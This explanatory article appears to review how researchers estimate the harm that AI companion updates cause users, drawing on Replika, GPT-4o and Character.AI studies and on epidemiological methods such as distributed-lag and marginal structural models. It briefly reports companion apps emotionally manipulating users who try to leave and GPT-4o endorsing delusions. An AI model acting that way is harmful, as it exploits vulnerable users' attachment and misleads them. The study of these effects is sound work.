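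For the 2024 paper, two researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika. People are much more credible when they attribute sadness to a companion that flirted yesterday and refuses today than when they explain a year-long decline in mood, which they often get wrong. These explanations, together with the size and timing of the jump, make a convincing case that the Replika update caused immediate distress among people who posted.

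### Words and diagnoses

The two studies of Replika give different estimates of how much distress rose, though they cover nearly the same weeks in early 2023. The 2024 paper used a classifier trained on tweets, and its daily counts imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the update and 38% after it. The 2026 study used a language model as the classifier and found 13% and 38%. The rise is therefore either 13 or 25 percentage points. The studies may also have covered somewhat different forums. Since such choices can double the estimate, the results are better evidence that distress rose than of how much it rose.

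Posts that mention mental health were rare in the 2024 data. A search for phrases such as "I feel alone" found 4 posts before the update (0.13%) and 63 after it (0.65%). Researchers also read 100 posts that appeared to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 attributed it to changes in the user's Replika. "Joyful" posts also increased after the update, mainly because users were joking about it, sharing ways around the new filter, or expressing affection for the old companion.

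In the 2026 study, posts about losing a friend or partner were more than ten times as likely as other posts to mention mental health. The researchers see this as closer to grief than to disappointment with a product. But post length could explain some of this association, since a long personal post has more room to mention both loss and mental health than a one-line complaint about a bug. De Freitas acknowledges that the study measured language without clinical assessments, and that people on Reddit may have fewer offline friends or use the apps more heavily than most.

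### Testing the explanation with imagined updates

De Freitas and colleagues think people grieve because the companion no longer seems to be the same individual. They tested this in the 2024 paper by randomly assigning users of companion apps to imagine different updates, so news coverage and changing forum membership can't explain differences between the groups.

In one experiment, 320 people imagined that their companion had either stayed the same or turned cold and begun rejecting them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn, on a 100-point scale.

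| | No way back | Option to restore the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When a companion turned cold, the mourning people expected to feel rose by 42 points if they could not restore it and by 23 if they could. The option to restore helped people whose companion had changed but slightly upset those whose companion had not, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

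A second experiment, with 302 people, tested reactions to technical improvements. Mourning averaged 13.9 for an unchanged companion, 21.4 for one that understood language better, and 40.0 for one that could talk to thousands more people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Ratings of how much the companion had lost its identity rose in the same order, from 18 to 46 to 57. An update can therefore improve the software and still feel like a loss to users, and a developer who tests only for technical regressions could miss that loss.

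These experiments show that the type of update affects how much people expect to mourn. They are weaker evidence that perceived loss of identity is the reason, because the researchers randomised the type of update but not whether participants perceived a loss of identity. Someone who dislikes the imagined change may rate both lost identity and mourning highly. Participants were also predicting their feelings about an imaginary update, and they might feel differently a month after a real one.

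### The update and the design before it

In another invented example, users of a companion app score 10 on a distress scale while they have it and 50 after the company withdraws it in an update. Had the company built a plain assistant instead, the same people would have scored 10 with it and 12 after losing it. The update caused the whole 40-point rise if the alternative was leaving the companion alone, but the earlier design caused 38 of those points if the alternative was withdrawing a plain assistant. Both claims are correct, but they assign responsibility to different decisions, perhaps made years apart.

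The removal of erotic roleplay explains why Replika users were distressed in February 2023, but not why losing a piece of software felt like losing a partner. In a 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Got emotional wellness app it may be doing more harm than good*, De Freitas pointed to design features such as humanlike presentation, constant validation and close personalisation, which build an attachment that leaves people vulnerable to updates. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts vulnerability to a product's discontinuation as a harmful trait of the companion itself, though it describes the causal pathways it proposes as speculative.

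Some evidence suggests that attachment builds up beforehand. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used interviews, focus groups and a four-week diary to study 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted towards personal ones, often without noticing. One participant realised this only when wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. Vecchione and colleagues link this growing reliance to features such as default validation and weak cues to stop, but also to the cost of therapy and a lack of people to talk to. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much each contributed.

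Dai and colleagues found a similar build-up in posts on r/ChatGPT. They fitted a line that could change slope at any of twelve major model releases:

share of posts on a topic at time t = β0 + Σ γ_j · max(0, t − τ_j)

Here τ_j is the date of release j, and γ_j is the change in slope from that date. The model is the interrupted time series with b3 but no b2, repeated for each release. Posts about therapy and about personal attachment to ChatGPT both began to rise more steeply at GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024, fifteen months before GPT-5 replaced it. But the model allows the slope to change only at release dates, so it could attribute to GPT-4o a rise that began a few weeks earlier or later for another reason, such as the memory feature OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and more posts about attachment do not necessarily mean that anyone was worse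 off.

Grief at losing a companion also doesn't show that the companion was harmful, since people mourn good friends too. In the 2024 paper, Replika users expected to mourn their pet more than their companion, but that wouldn't suggest the pet had been bad for them. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a working paper in which De Freitas lists distress at separation as one of four markers of attachment in general. He adds that attachment can become dysfunctional when a companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update. If so, an update could cause some of the unhealthy dependence that seems to predate it.

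Researchers don't agree on what to call these bonds. De Freitas told Infobae that the harm comes from companies breaking the bond abruptly, not from the bond itself. He said that what his team saw resembled lost attachment more than addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found insufficient evidence for either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (De Freitas and Cohen, 2025) lists ambiguous loss and dysfunctional dependence as separate risks, which seems right because each can occur without the other. For example, someone can depend on a chatbot for years at the expense of their friendships and never lose access to it.

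A rise in negative posts therefore doesn't reliably show whether a company should have made a change. Withdrawing a chatbot that had been slowly isolating its users would produce much the same rise as withdrawing one that had been helping them. In replay tests, GPT-4o endorsed delusions far more often than its successors, yet its removal set off the protests. Restoring it eases users' grief but also exposes them again to any harm it was causing.

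De Freitas and his colleagues recommend gradual updates and access to earlier versions, which address the shock of withdrawal. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) argues for deliberately designed endings, which no platform yet offers. Neither approach would prevent dependence from forming. Preventing it would require changes to the design, such as how a companion responds when someone tries to leave. When De Freitas's team said goodbye to popular companion apps 1,200 times, 37% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation to keep the user talking.

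The reaction to a withdrawal shows that some users were strongly attached by that date, but it is only indirect evidence of a slow harm. It does not show when the attachment formed, which version encouraged it, or whether those users' lives had been getting worse in the meantime. If people who had used the old version for longer reacted more strongly, the reason could be that the most attached users were also the most likely to keep using it. A stronger test needs measurements of the same people from before they became attached. Matched comparisons of Replika users, such as *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), try to approximate this.

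## Character.AI reviews by app version: separating the effects of many updates

The Replika and GPT-5 studies each examined one large change with a known date. Most changes to a chatbot are smaller, and they can come so often that one update's effects are still emerging when the next arrives. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) compares successive versions of the Character.AI app.

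Munira and Manikonda collected all 210,840 public reviews of Character.AI on Google Play from May 2023 to September 2025. Each review came with a rating from one to five stars and an app version. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative, which was about a quarter of the total (53,927).

They then ordered the versions, subtracted each version's mean rating from the next one's, and labelled a version a "shock" if the mean rose or fell by more than 0.3 stars. Ratings rose and fell repeatedly without a lasting trend, and the falls were often larger than the rises. The negative reviews were mostly about the content filter, login failures, ads and paid features, technical faults, and replies that had got worse. Many users asked for the old version back.

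Munira and Manikonda also used LIWC, software that counts words in emotional categories. Negative reviews of shock versions contained slightly more anger and sadness, and slightly less positive emotion, than negative reviews of other versions. The small differences are unsurprising because all of these reviewers were already unhappy enough to give one or two stars. A version that upset twice as many people could double the number of negative reviews without making each one angrier.

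Some negative reviews mentioned addiction or mental health. Among those containing the word "mental", recurring phrases included "grown addiction" and "mental health massive downfall" (the software had removed common words). The paper doesn't give the number of these reviews or break them down by version. Its search also excluded five-star reviews, so it missed any from users who liked the app but couldn't stop using it.

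### Why the version with bad reviews may not be the harmful one

The average change between versions, ignoring direction, was about 0.3 stars, so a "shock" is any change larger than average. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 42% of versions would count as shocks. Chance alone could produce many of these when versions have few reviews. With 50 reviews per version and a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the average ratings of two versions would differ by more than 0.3 stars about a third of the time, even if users liked both equally.

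The cutoff also detects sudden problems better than gradual ones. If one bad version lowers the mean rating from 4.0 to 3.5 and the next restores it, both changes count as shocks. Five successive falls of 0.2 would lower the mean by a full star, but none of them would count as a shock.

Delayed harms are a bigger problem because the study matches each review only to the version current when the user wrote it. If a January version makes someone dependent and they complain in March, the study links their review to the March version. Munira and Manikonda did not follow individuals, so they could not check which version a reviewer had used in January. They don't claim to have shown that any version harmed anyone, and acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of versions from other influences.

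Even the current app version may not identify the current model. Google's *Class UserComment*, a page of developer documentation, defines a review's version code as the app version installed when the user wrote the review, and warns that it may be missing. But the language model runs on Character.AI's servers, so the company can replace it without updating the app.

PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported on 28 April 2026 that Character.AI had made Pipsqueak 2 the default model for free accounts and moved existing chats to the latest model, but kept some older models in a menu for a while. According to another PiunikaWeb (2026) report, the company then released an experimental variant over several days, which users had to select in the chat settings. Two people with the same app version could therefore have been talking to different models.

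Those changes came after the study period. During the period, in August 2025, Character.AI announced a new free model together with changes to its content filter, and TechIssuesToday reported that the model had recently disappeared for many users without notice.

### Estimating an effect at each delay

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with air pollution. Pollution on several earlier days may contribute to today's deaths, and the effects overlap. One of their standard tools is the *distributed-lag model*, a regression that estimates a separate effect of an exposure at each delay:

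Y_t = a + Σ b_k·X_(t−k) + controls

plus random error. The sum runs from k = 0 to the longest delay the analyst allows. For a chatbot, Y_t could be the number of users who newly report dependence in week t, and X_t the percentage of clingy replies that the model running that week gives to a fixed set of test prompts. If several versions run at once, X_t is their average, weighted by the share of conversations each one handles.

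X has to be a score for each version's behaviour, because using version numbers would leave too many effects to estimate. With 50 versions and delays of 0 to 12 weeks, an analyst would have to estimate 650 separate effects from only about 126 weeks of Character.AI reviews. A behaviour score reduces these to 13, one for each delay, by assuming that two equally clingy versions do equal harm.

The coefficient b_k is the expected number of extra cases this week for each extra point of clinginess k weeks ago, if the score in every other week stays the same. The sum Σ b_k, called the *cumulative effect*, is the total number of extra cases caused by raising the score one point for a single week. It is also the number of extra cases per week that would eventually result from raising the score one point permanently.

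Suppose a harm peaks eight weeks after exposure, with b_6 = 0.5, b_7 = 1, b_8 = 2, b_9 = 1, b_10 = 0.5 and every other coefficient zero. The cumulative effect is 5. In week 0, an update raises the share of clingy replies by 10 percentage points, from 10% to 20%.

| Week | Extra cases if the company reverses the update after one week | Extra cases if it keeps the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
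| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 20 | 35 |
| 9 | 10 | 45 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 11 | 0 | 50 |

One week of exposure causes 50 cases in total, so permanent exposure eventually causes 50 cases every week. If the company reverses the update at the start of week 12, new cases start falling in week 18 and return to normal in week 22.

In practice the analyst knows X and Y and has to estimate the coefficients. *Time series regression studies in environmental epidemiology* (Bhaskaran, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2013) does this with daily ozone levels and deaths in London from 2002 to 2006. Before adjustment, each extra 10 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre was associated with 0.9% fewer deaths, because ozone is highest in summer and deaths are highest in winter. After controlling for season and long-term trends, it was associated with 0.7% more deaths. Controlling for temperature as well reduced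 the increase to 0.3%, which was no longer statistically significant.

Those figures relate deaths to ozone on the same day. When Bhaskaran and colleagues tested other delays one at a time, ozone appeared to raise deaths one to five days later. When they put all delays from zero to seven days into one model, they found evidence of an effect only at one and two days. The separate estimates for the other delays had partly reflected the effects of ozone at neighbouring delays.

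A study of chatbots would also need to control for season and other product changes. In 2026, for example, 404 Media reported that Character.AI had introduced the Pipsqueak 2 model at around the same time as it added ads and tightened limits on free use. Any of these changes could upset users, but a behaviour score would capture only the change of model.

### When the updates overlap

If updates come every two weeks, four versions fall inside an eight-week lag. How hard it is to separate their effects depends on how the behaviour score changes.

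The worst case is steady drift. If every update makes the model 2 points clingier, the score eight weeks ago is always 8 points below today's. The two scores rise and fall together, so regression can't distinguish harm that follows exposure immediately from harm that follows eight weeks later. Steady growth in the number of users could also explain the same rise in cases.

Scores that go up and down give the model more information, but scores in neighbouring weeks will usually still be similar. Suppose the scores at two delays have a correlation of 0.95. The variance of each estimated effect is then multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about ten, compared with uncorrelated scores, so the analyst would need about ten times as much data to get the same precision. In simulations with strong correlation over time, *Borrowing Strength Across Exposures and Outcomes via Index Models for Multi-pollutant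 Mixtures* (2025) likewise found that the data only weakly identified the weight of each delay.

The cumulative effect can be estimated much more accurately than the individual coefficients, because an error that makes one coefficient too high tends to make the adjacent one too low. A developer may therefore learn that clinginess causes dependence without learning how long it takes. That is enough to justify making the model less clingy, but not to identify which version caused a particular month's cases.

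The next table shows how much the delay matters. It divides 50 extra cases reported in week 20 among four versions, each 10 points clingier than the original model. The first calculation uses the coefficients from the earlier example, and the second shifts them two weeks later.

| Version | Weeks in use | Cases if harm peaks after 8 weeks | Cases if harm peaks after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 to 9 | 0 | 15 |
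| 6 | 10 to 11 | 15 | 30 |
| 7 | 12 to 13 | 30 | 5 |
| 8 | 14 to 15 | 5 | 0 |

A two-week error in the lag leaves the total unchanged but shifts most of the blame from version 7 to versions 5 and 6.

### What analysts do about it

One remedy is to assume that effects change smoothly with delay. Instead of estimating thirteen unrelated coefficients, an analyst might fit them to a curve such as b_k = c_0 + c_1·k + c_2·k², which has only three unknowns. More flexible curves work the same way. In simulations, *Smooth and shape-constrained quantile distributed lag models* (2024) found that methods without a smoothness requirement generally gave the largest errors. Methods that also required a single peak did well, but the true curves in that test had one peak. If an update upset some people immediately and made others dependent months later, its effects would have two peaks, and a single-peak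 model would misrepresent them.

A longer series also helps. Bhaskaran and colleagues say that pollution studies need thousands of days of data, with tens of events a day on average. The Character.AI reviews cover fewer than 900 days. Ozone also changes daily, whereas a model's score may change only when the company updates it, so 900 days with an update every two weeks would contain only about 64 changes. But if researchers wait several years for more data, the users and the app may change so much that the old coefficients no longer apply.

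Differences between people's exposure histories can partly make up for a short time series. *Treed distributed lag nonlinear models* (2020) simulated studies of air pollution in each of 37 weeks of pregnancy, using 300,463 observations, each with its own exposure history. A company that updates everyone at once creates only one history, but if users switch versions at different times, there are more histories to compare. Gasparrini (2013), in *Modeling exposure–lag–response associations with distributed lag non-linear models*, extended distributed lag non-linear models to such individual records.

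As with an interrupted time series, the analyst should also fix the longest delay before looking at the results. The choice can still be wrong, as Gasparrini, Armstrong and Kenward (2010) showed in *Distributed lag non-linear models*, using 5,114 days of temperatures and deaths in New York. Their main model allowed delays of up to 30 days and estimated that moderate cold raised the risk of death by 30%. A simpler model that averaged the temperature over two days estimated an increase of 6%, probably because the effects of cold last much longer than that. Averaging over 31 days was too long for moderate heat, which acts quickly, and reduced its estimated effect from 7% to 1%.

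Long-delayed effects are also harder to distinguish from seasonal changes. The New York data seemed to show fewer deaths than usual some weeks after extreme heat, but this drop disappeared when Gasparrini and colleagues controlled more closely for season. Estimates of a harm that takes months to develop would be even more sensitive to how closely the analysis controls for season.

### Checking whether future updates predict present harm

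Next month's update cannot have caused this month's loneliness. If it still predicts this month's loneliness after the analyst accounts for past exposure, something is wrong with the model. The analyst may have left out a confounder that affects both, such as a growing share of lonely users.

*A Method for Detection of Residual Confounding* (Flanders, Klein and colleagues, 2011) turns this idea into a test. The analyst adds a future exposure, such as X_(t+1), to the regression and divides its coefficient by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is a warning of residual confounding. For a chatbot, the future exposure should come from the next version, since next week's model may be the same as this week's.

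Flanders and colleagues simulated emergency visits for asthma in Atlanta and deliberately left variables out of the analysis. With the correct model, the test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. It raised a warning in 77% of simulations when they left out the day of the week, but in only 24% when they left out temperature, even though omitting temperature caused nearly twice as much bias. Passing the test is therefore only weak reassurance, and although failing it is more informative, measurement error or a badly specified model can also cause a failure. *Integrating causal inference and machine learning to quantify climate-malaria relationships*, a study of Colombian municipalities, reported a failure when the next month's rainfall and temperature predicted the current month's malaria.

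The test assumes that the outcome doesn't affect later exposure. This is usually reasonable for ozone, although Flanders and colleagues note that it would fail if officials restricted driving after a rise in asthma visits. Chatbot developers routinely change their products in response to users. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update after reviewing user feedback, and according to TechIssuesToday, Character.AI's August 2025 changes responded to months of complaints. If distress this month leads a company to make its chatbot less clingy next month, future exposure will predict present distress even without a confounder. The company's response could also cancel out the association that a real confounder would produce, so that a faulty statistical model passes the test.

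A partial solution is to test only updates whose content and release date the developer had decided before the distress occurred. Complaints about the distress cannot have shaped those updates, but identifying such updates requires the developer's internal records.

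## Following the same people over months: Replika users and panel surveys

Reviews and forum posts come from a changing group of people. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people and comparing each person's later state with their earlier one. Some have done this with public posts, and others have surveyed a *panel*, a fixed group who answer the same questions several times.

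### Replika users before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues followed Reddit users from a year before to a year after they first posted in a forum about Replika. Of the 10,643 people who had posted on the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025, they kept the 3,451 who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", which suggested that these people used the app.

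The team compared them with three other groups, who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about films and cute animals. People in the last group had no starting date, so the team made one up for each person.

Replika users differ from other Reddit users in many ways, so the researchers used matching to reduce these differences. A statistical model estimated each person's *propensity score*, the probability that someone with their posting history would be a Replika user, based on how much they posted, which words they used, and how often their posts already showed signs of loneliness, depression and similar problems. The researchers then compared Replika users only with people who had similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group. The largest remaining difference on any of these characteristics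 was 0.23 standard deviations, just inside the usual limit of 0.25.

The team measured outcomes with software trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch. The software estimated what share of each person's posts showed signs of problems such as loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

Matching only deals with differences that the researchers measured. Difference-in-differences also removes unmeasured differences, provided they stay constant. Here is an invented example, using the share of posts that sound lonely:

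| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika users | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
| Similar non-users | 8% | 9% | +1 point |

Replika users are 4 points above non-users in the first year and 6 points above them in the second. Users rise by 3 points and non-users by 1, so the estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 points. This assumes that without Replika, its users would also have risen by 1 point, to 13%.

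This is the *parallel trends* assumption, and we can't test it with the four numbers. If many people took up Replika after a breakup and their share would have risen to 15% anyway, the true effect would be zero. If they took it up at their loneliest and their share would otherwise have fallen to 10%, the true effect would be 5 points. Yuan and colleagues report that their data supported the assumption. But similar trends in the year before people joined are only partial reassurance, because they wouldn't reflect a breakup in the week someone joined.

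The next table gives their difference-in-differences estimates. The paper reports them as percentages, which for a share of posts presumably means percentage points.

| Signs of | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with general forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
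| Stress | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |

The paper also gives relative differences between the matched groups, of 63% to 106% for loneliness and 28% to 52% for suicidal thoughts, which sound far more alarming. A small absolute difference can be a large relative one when the outcome is rare. For example, an increase of half a percentage point, from 0.5% to 1% of posts, doubles the rate.

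Replika users' loneliness measure rose by only 0.03, while it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the comparison groups. The estimated harm therefore comes almost entirely from an improvement in the comparison groups that Replika users didn't share.

Matching alone can create this pattern. If Replika users are generally lonelier than film fans, a good match for a Replika user is a film fan whose posts sounded unusually lonely that year. Some of these film fans were only having a bad year, and their loneliness scores would fall the next year even if Replika had no effect. Yuan and colleagues matched people partly on earlier signs of loneliness, so this could explain some of the result.

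The starting date is another weakness. Someone may chat with Replika for months before posting about it, so the "before" year may include time when they were already using it. Every post in a Replika forum also falls after the starting date by definition, and people there talk about loneliness. One poster asked whether Replika could help with it. Unless the analysis excludes those posts, a change of subject could look like a decline in wellbeing.

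For people who joined the forums in early 2023, the "after" year includes Replika's removal of erotic roleplay. The comparison groups didn't go through that, so subtracting their change doesn't remove its effect. The estimate may therefore combine harm from using Replika with distress at that update.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps in the United States. One had stopped seeing the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." This person had tried to put human contact first but kept ending up in bed, chatting. Another had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend, and it helped. The interviews suggest how a companion could make someone lonelier, though they can't show how often this happens.

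Helpful and harmful effects could also cancel out in an average. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave survey, was designed to look for both. In its model, a chatbot's support can comfort lonely students directly but it can also make them more anxious about talking to people.

### Surveying people again a year later

Researchers can use surveys to ask about loneliness or dependence directly instead of inferring them from posts. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up with participants in a five-week experiment. The participants had answered surveys before and after the experiment, in June and August 2024, and answered another in August 2025. Of the 149 who finished the experiment, 114 answered the last survey.

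The outcome was problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. It was uncommon. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People with stronger motives for using AI in August 2024 reported more problematic use a year later, whether they wanted company, escape, entertainment or practical help.

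The purpose of AI use seemed to matter more than its frequency. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and later problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. These percentages come from separate models, and Suh and colleagues warn that they are unstable in such a small sample, but they are still a reason to record the purpose of use as well as the hours. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, also distinguished conversation and advice from tasks such as programming and translation.

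Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in the last survey, so they can't show that anyone's use became more problematic. A person who was already struggling in 2024 would probably have had strong motives then and a high problematic-use score in 2025. They also measured the purpose of use only in the last survey, so they can't tell whether emotional use came before problematic use or resulted from it.

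The people who dropped out were probably at higher risk. At the start, 74% of them reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Among those who stayed, 25 people newly reported a condition over the year and only two stopped reporting one. Neither frequency of AI use nor problematic use was related to having a condition at follow-up, so these results don't show that AI caused the increase.

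In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often come to rely on AI for emotional support without seeking it. Their main longitudinal evidence is a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations led to a 5.4% fall and a 9.5% rise, and preferences hardly changed with non-personal topics.

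In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness or dependence, which are distinct from a preference for AI. Shi and colleagues think the change in preference could reinforce itself, because each good experience with AI makes a person more likely to go back to it. If they are right, one version of a chatbot could start a habit that later versions continue, but two measurements four weeks apart can't test that.

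### Which came first

A *cross-lagged model* uses repeated surveys to estimate both the effect of chatbot use on loneliness and the effect of loneliness on chatbot use:

loneliness_t = a + b·loneliness_(t−1) + c·use_(t−1)

use_t = d + e·use_(t−1) + f·loneliness_(t−1)

plus random error in each equation. Here t is one survey and t−1 the survey before it. The coefficient c compares people who were equally lonely at the earlier survey, and shows how much lonelier the heavier users were at the later one. The coefficient f does the reverse, comparing people who used chatbots equally and showing how much more the lonelier ones used them later.

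In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn tested both directions by surveying the same panel four times in a year. Emotional isolation increased four months after chatbot use did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. They found no significant effect on social connection, and Dunn's explanation is that feeling connected is part of a person's stable self-image, which chatbot use is less likely to change. In her other research, people felt more connected immediately after talking to a chatbot. The short-term and long-term effects may therefore be opposite, so a survey taken right after a conversation could be misleading about the following months.

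Stable differences between people can distort the estimates from a cross-lagged model. Suppose Ana has few friends, usually scores 60 for loneliness and uses a chatbot 10 hours a week. Ben usually scores 40 and uses it 2 hours a week. Their use never changes and has no effect on their loneliness. At one survey, Ana is having a good month and Ben a bad one, so both score 50. By the next survey, Ana is back at 60 and Ben at 40. The model adjusts for their earlier scores, which were equal, so the new 20-point gap looks like an effect of Ana's 8 extra hours of weekly use, or 2.5 points per hour.

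*Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) discusses the *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, which reduces this problem by giving each person their own usual level of chatbot use and loneliness. Researchers can then test whether someone who uses a chatbot more than usual later becomes lonelier than usual. Ana's and Ben's use stays at its usual level throughout, so it can't explain their changes in loneliness.

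The model needs at least three survey waves, and it can miss slow harms. If two years of use had already raised Ana's loneliness from 45 to 60 before the first survey, the model would treat 60 as her usual level and would not detect the harm. It also can't correct for events that change a person's life between surveys. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that Folk and Dunn tracked events such as breakups and moves for this reason.

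Zhang and colleagues had only two waves of Character.AI users, so they couldn't separate usual levels from changes in this way, but they did control for each person's initial well-being. Heavier use at the start didn't directly predict lower well-being a year later. But people who started as heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being. Through this indirect route, each extra standard deviation of initial intensity was associated with well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower, a very small difference.

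At the second survey, heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. Their data are equally compatible with less company leading to more chatbot use, because they measured in-person time only in the second survey, alongside use and well-being. Someone whose best friend moved away in month eleven might have had less company, used the chatbot more and felt worse as a result.

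### When loneliness is both cause and effect

Suppose heavy use makes people lonelier and loneliness then makes them use the chatbot more. Loneliness halfway through the year is then partly a result of earlier use, but it also confounds the effect of later use. An analyst estimating the effect of use over the whole year will get a biased estimate whether they ignore midyear loneliness or hold it fixed.

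In an invented example, 2,000 people toss a coin to decide whether to use a chatbot heavily or lightly for the first half of the year. By midyear, 60% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users are lonely. In the second half, everyone chooses for themselves, and 80% of the lonely people and 20% of the others choose heavy use. Each person's final loneliness score is 40, plus 10 if they were lonely at midyear, plus 5 if they used the chatbot heavily in the second half.

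If everyone had used it heavily all year, the average would have been 40 + 6 + 5 = 51. If everyone had used it lightly, the average would have been 40 + 2 = 42. The true effect of a year's heavy use is therefore 9 points. The table shows the people who didn't switch.

| Use all year | At midyear | People | Final score | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | lonely | 480 | 55 | 2.5 | 1,200 |
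| Heavy | not lonely | 80 | 45 | 10 | 800 |
| Light | lonely | 40 | 50 | 10 | 400 |
| Light | not lonely | 640 | 40 | 2.5 | 1,600 |

Heavy users average 53.6 and light users 40.6. This 13-point difference is too large because people who were already lonely were more likely to choose heavy use in the second half. Among people with the same midyear loneliness, heavy and light users average 55 and 50, or 45 and 40, depending on their midyear level. This 5-point difference is too small because it leaves out the loneliness that heavy use had already caused by midyear.

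A *marginal structural model*, which Hernán and Robins cover in their textbook, uses weights instead of holding midyear loneliness fixed. Each person's weight is

1 / [ P(first-half use) × P(second-half use | first-half use, midyear loneliness) ]

where P means the probability of what that person actually did. A heavy user who wasn't lonely at midyear had a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of using the chatbot heavily all year, so she counts as 10 people. A lonely one had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and counts as 2.5. After weighting, 60% of the all-year heavy users were lonely at midyear, which is the share that heavy use in the first half actually produces. The weighted averages are 51 and 42, and the difference is the correct 9 points.

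The analyst can then include the people who switched, weighted in the same way, and fit

average final score = β0 + β1·(heavy in first half) + β2·(heavy in second half)

This gives β0 = 42, β1 = 4 and β2 = 5. Heavy use in the first half caused 4 of the 9 points, although its whole effect came through midyear loneliness.

Real studies have to estimate the probabilities, and the method works only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both use and later loneliness. An unrecorded breakup would bias the result just as it would in an ordinary regression. A few unusual answers could also decide the result when some histories are rare. If only 1% of people who weren't lonely chose heavy use in the second half, each of those who also used it heavily in the first half would count as 200 people. The method also needs a measurement of loneliness between the two periods of use. Zhang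 and colleagues' two surveys don't provide one, but a panel with four surveys, like Folk and Dunn's, could.

### From a product to a version

At best, these observational studies estimate the effect of using a product, averaged over whichever versions people used. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate changes in the AI systems from changes in the people using them. All of their participants answered in the same months, and the study measured AI use at follow-up as each participant's highest frequency of use on any one of 13 platforms.

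Zhang and colleagues' panel would have been better suited to studying updates. They recruited people from September 2024 to September 2025 and surveyed them again between August 2025 and May 2026, so the interval between surveys covered different months for different participants. With a dated list of Character.AI's model changes, the researchers could have estimated which versions each person had used, though people who joined the study early may differ from those who joined late.

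The company's logs would provide a better record of which version each person talked to in each period, how many conversations they had with it, and whether memory was on. An analyst could then replace "heavy use" in the statistical model with exposure to a particular version, or with a score for how clingy its replies were.

But knowing which version people used isn't enough if everyone switches at once. Suppose the company in the example had replaced its model at midyear. The 4 points would be the effect of heavy rather than light use of the old version in the first half, and the 5 points would be the effect of heavy rather than light use of the new version in the second. Neither is the effect of the update, which depends on how people would have fared with the old version in the second half. Weighting can't estimate that, because nobody used the old version then and the probability of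 doing so was zero.

If users can choose an older model from a menu, as some Character.AI users could, weighting can adjust for the measured reasons behind their choice. If the company instead releases the update to randomly chosen users first, it knows exactly how likely each person was to receive it, because it set that probability.

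## Two randomised trials with ChatGPT: assigned features and assigned abstention

A developer can choose at random who gets an update first, but outside researchers usually can't. They can still randomise which features people use, or whether people use AI at all, and two trials with ChatGPT did this.

### Four weeks of assigned conversations

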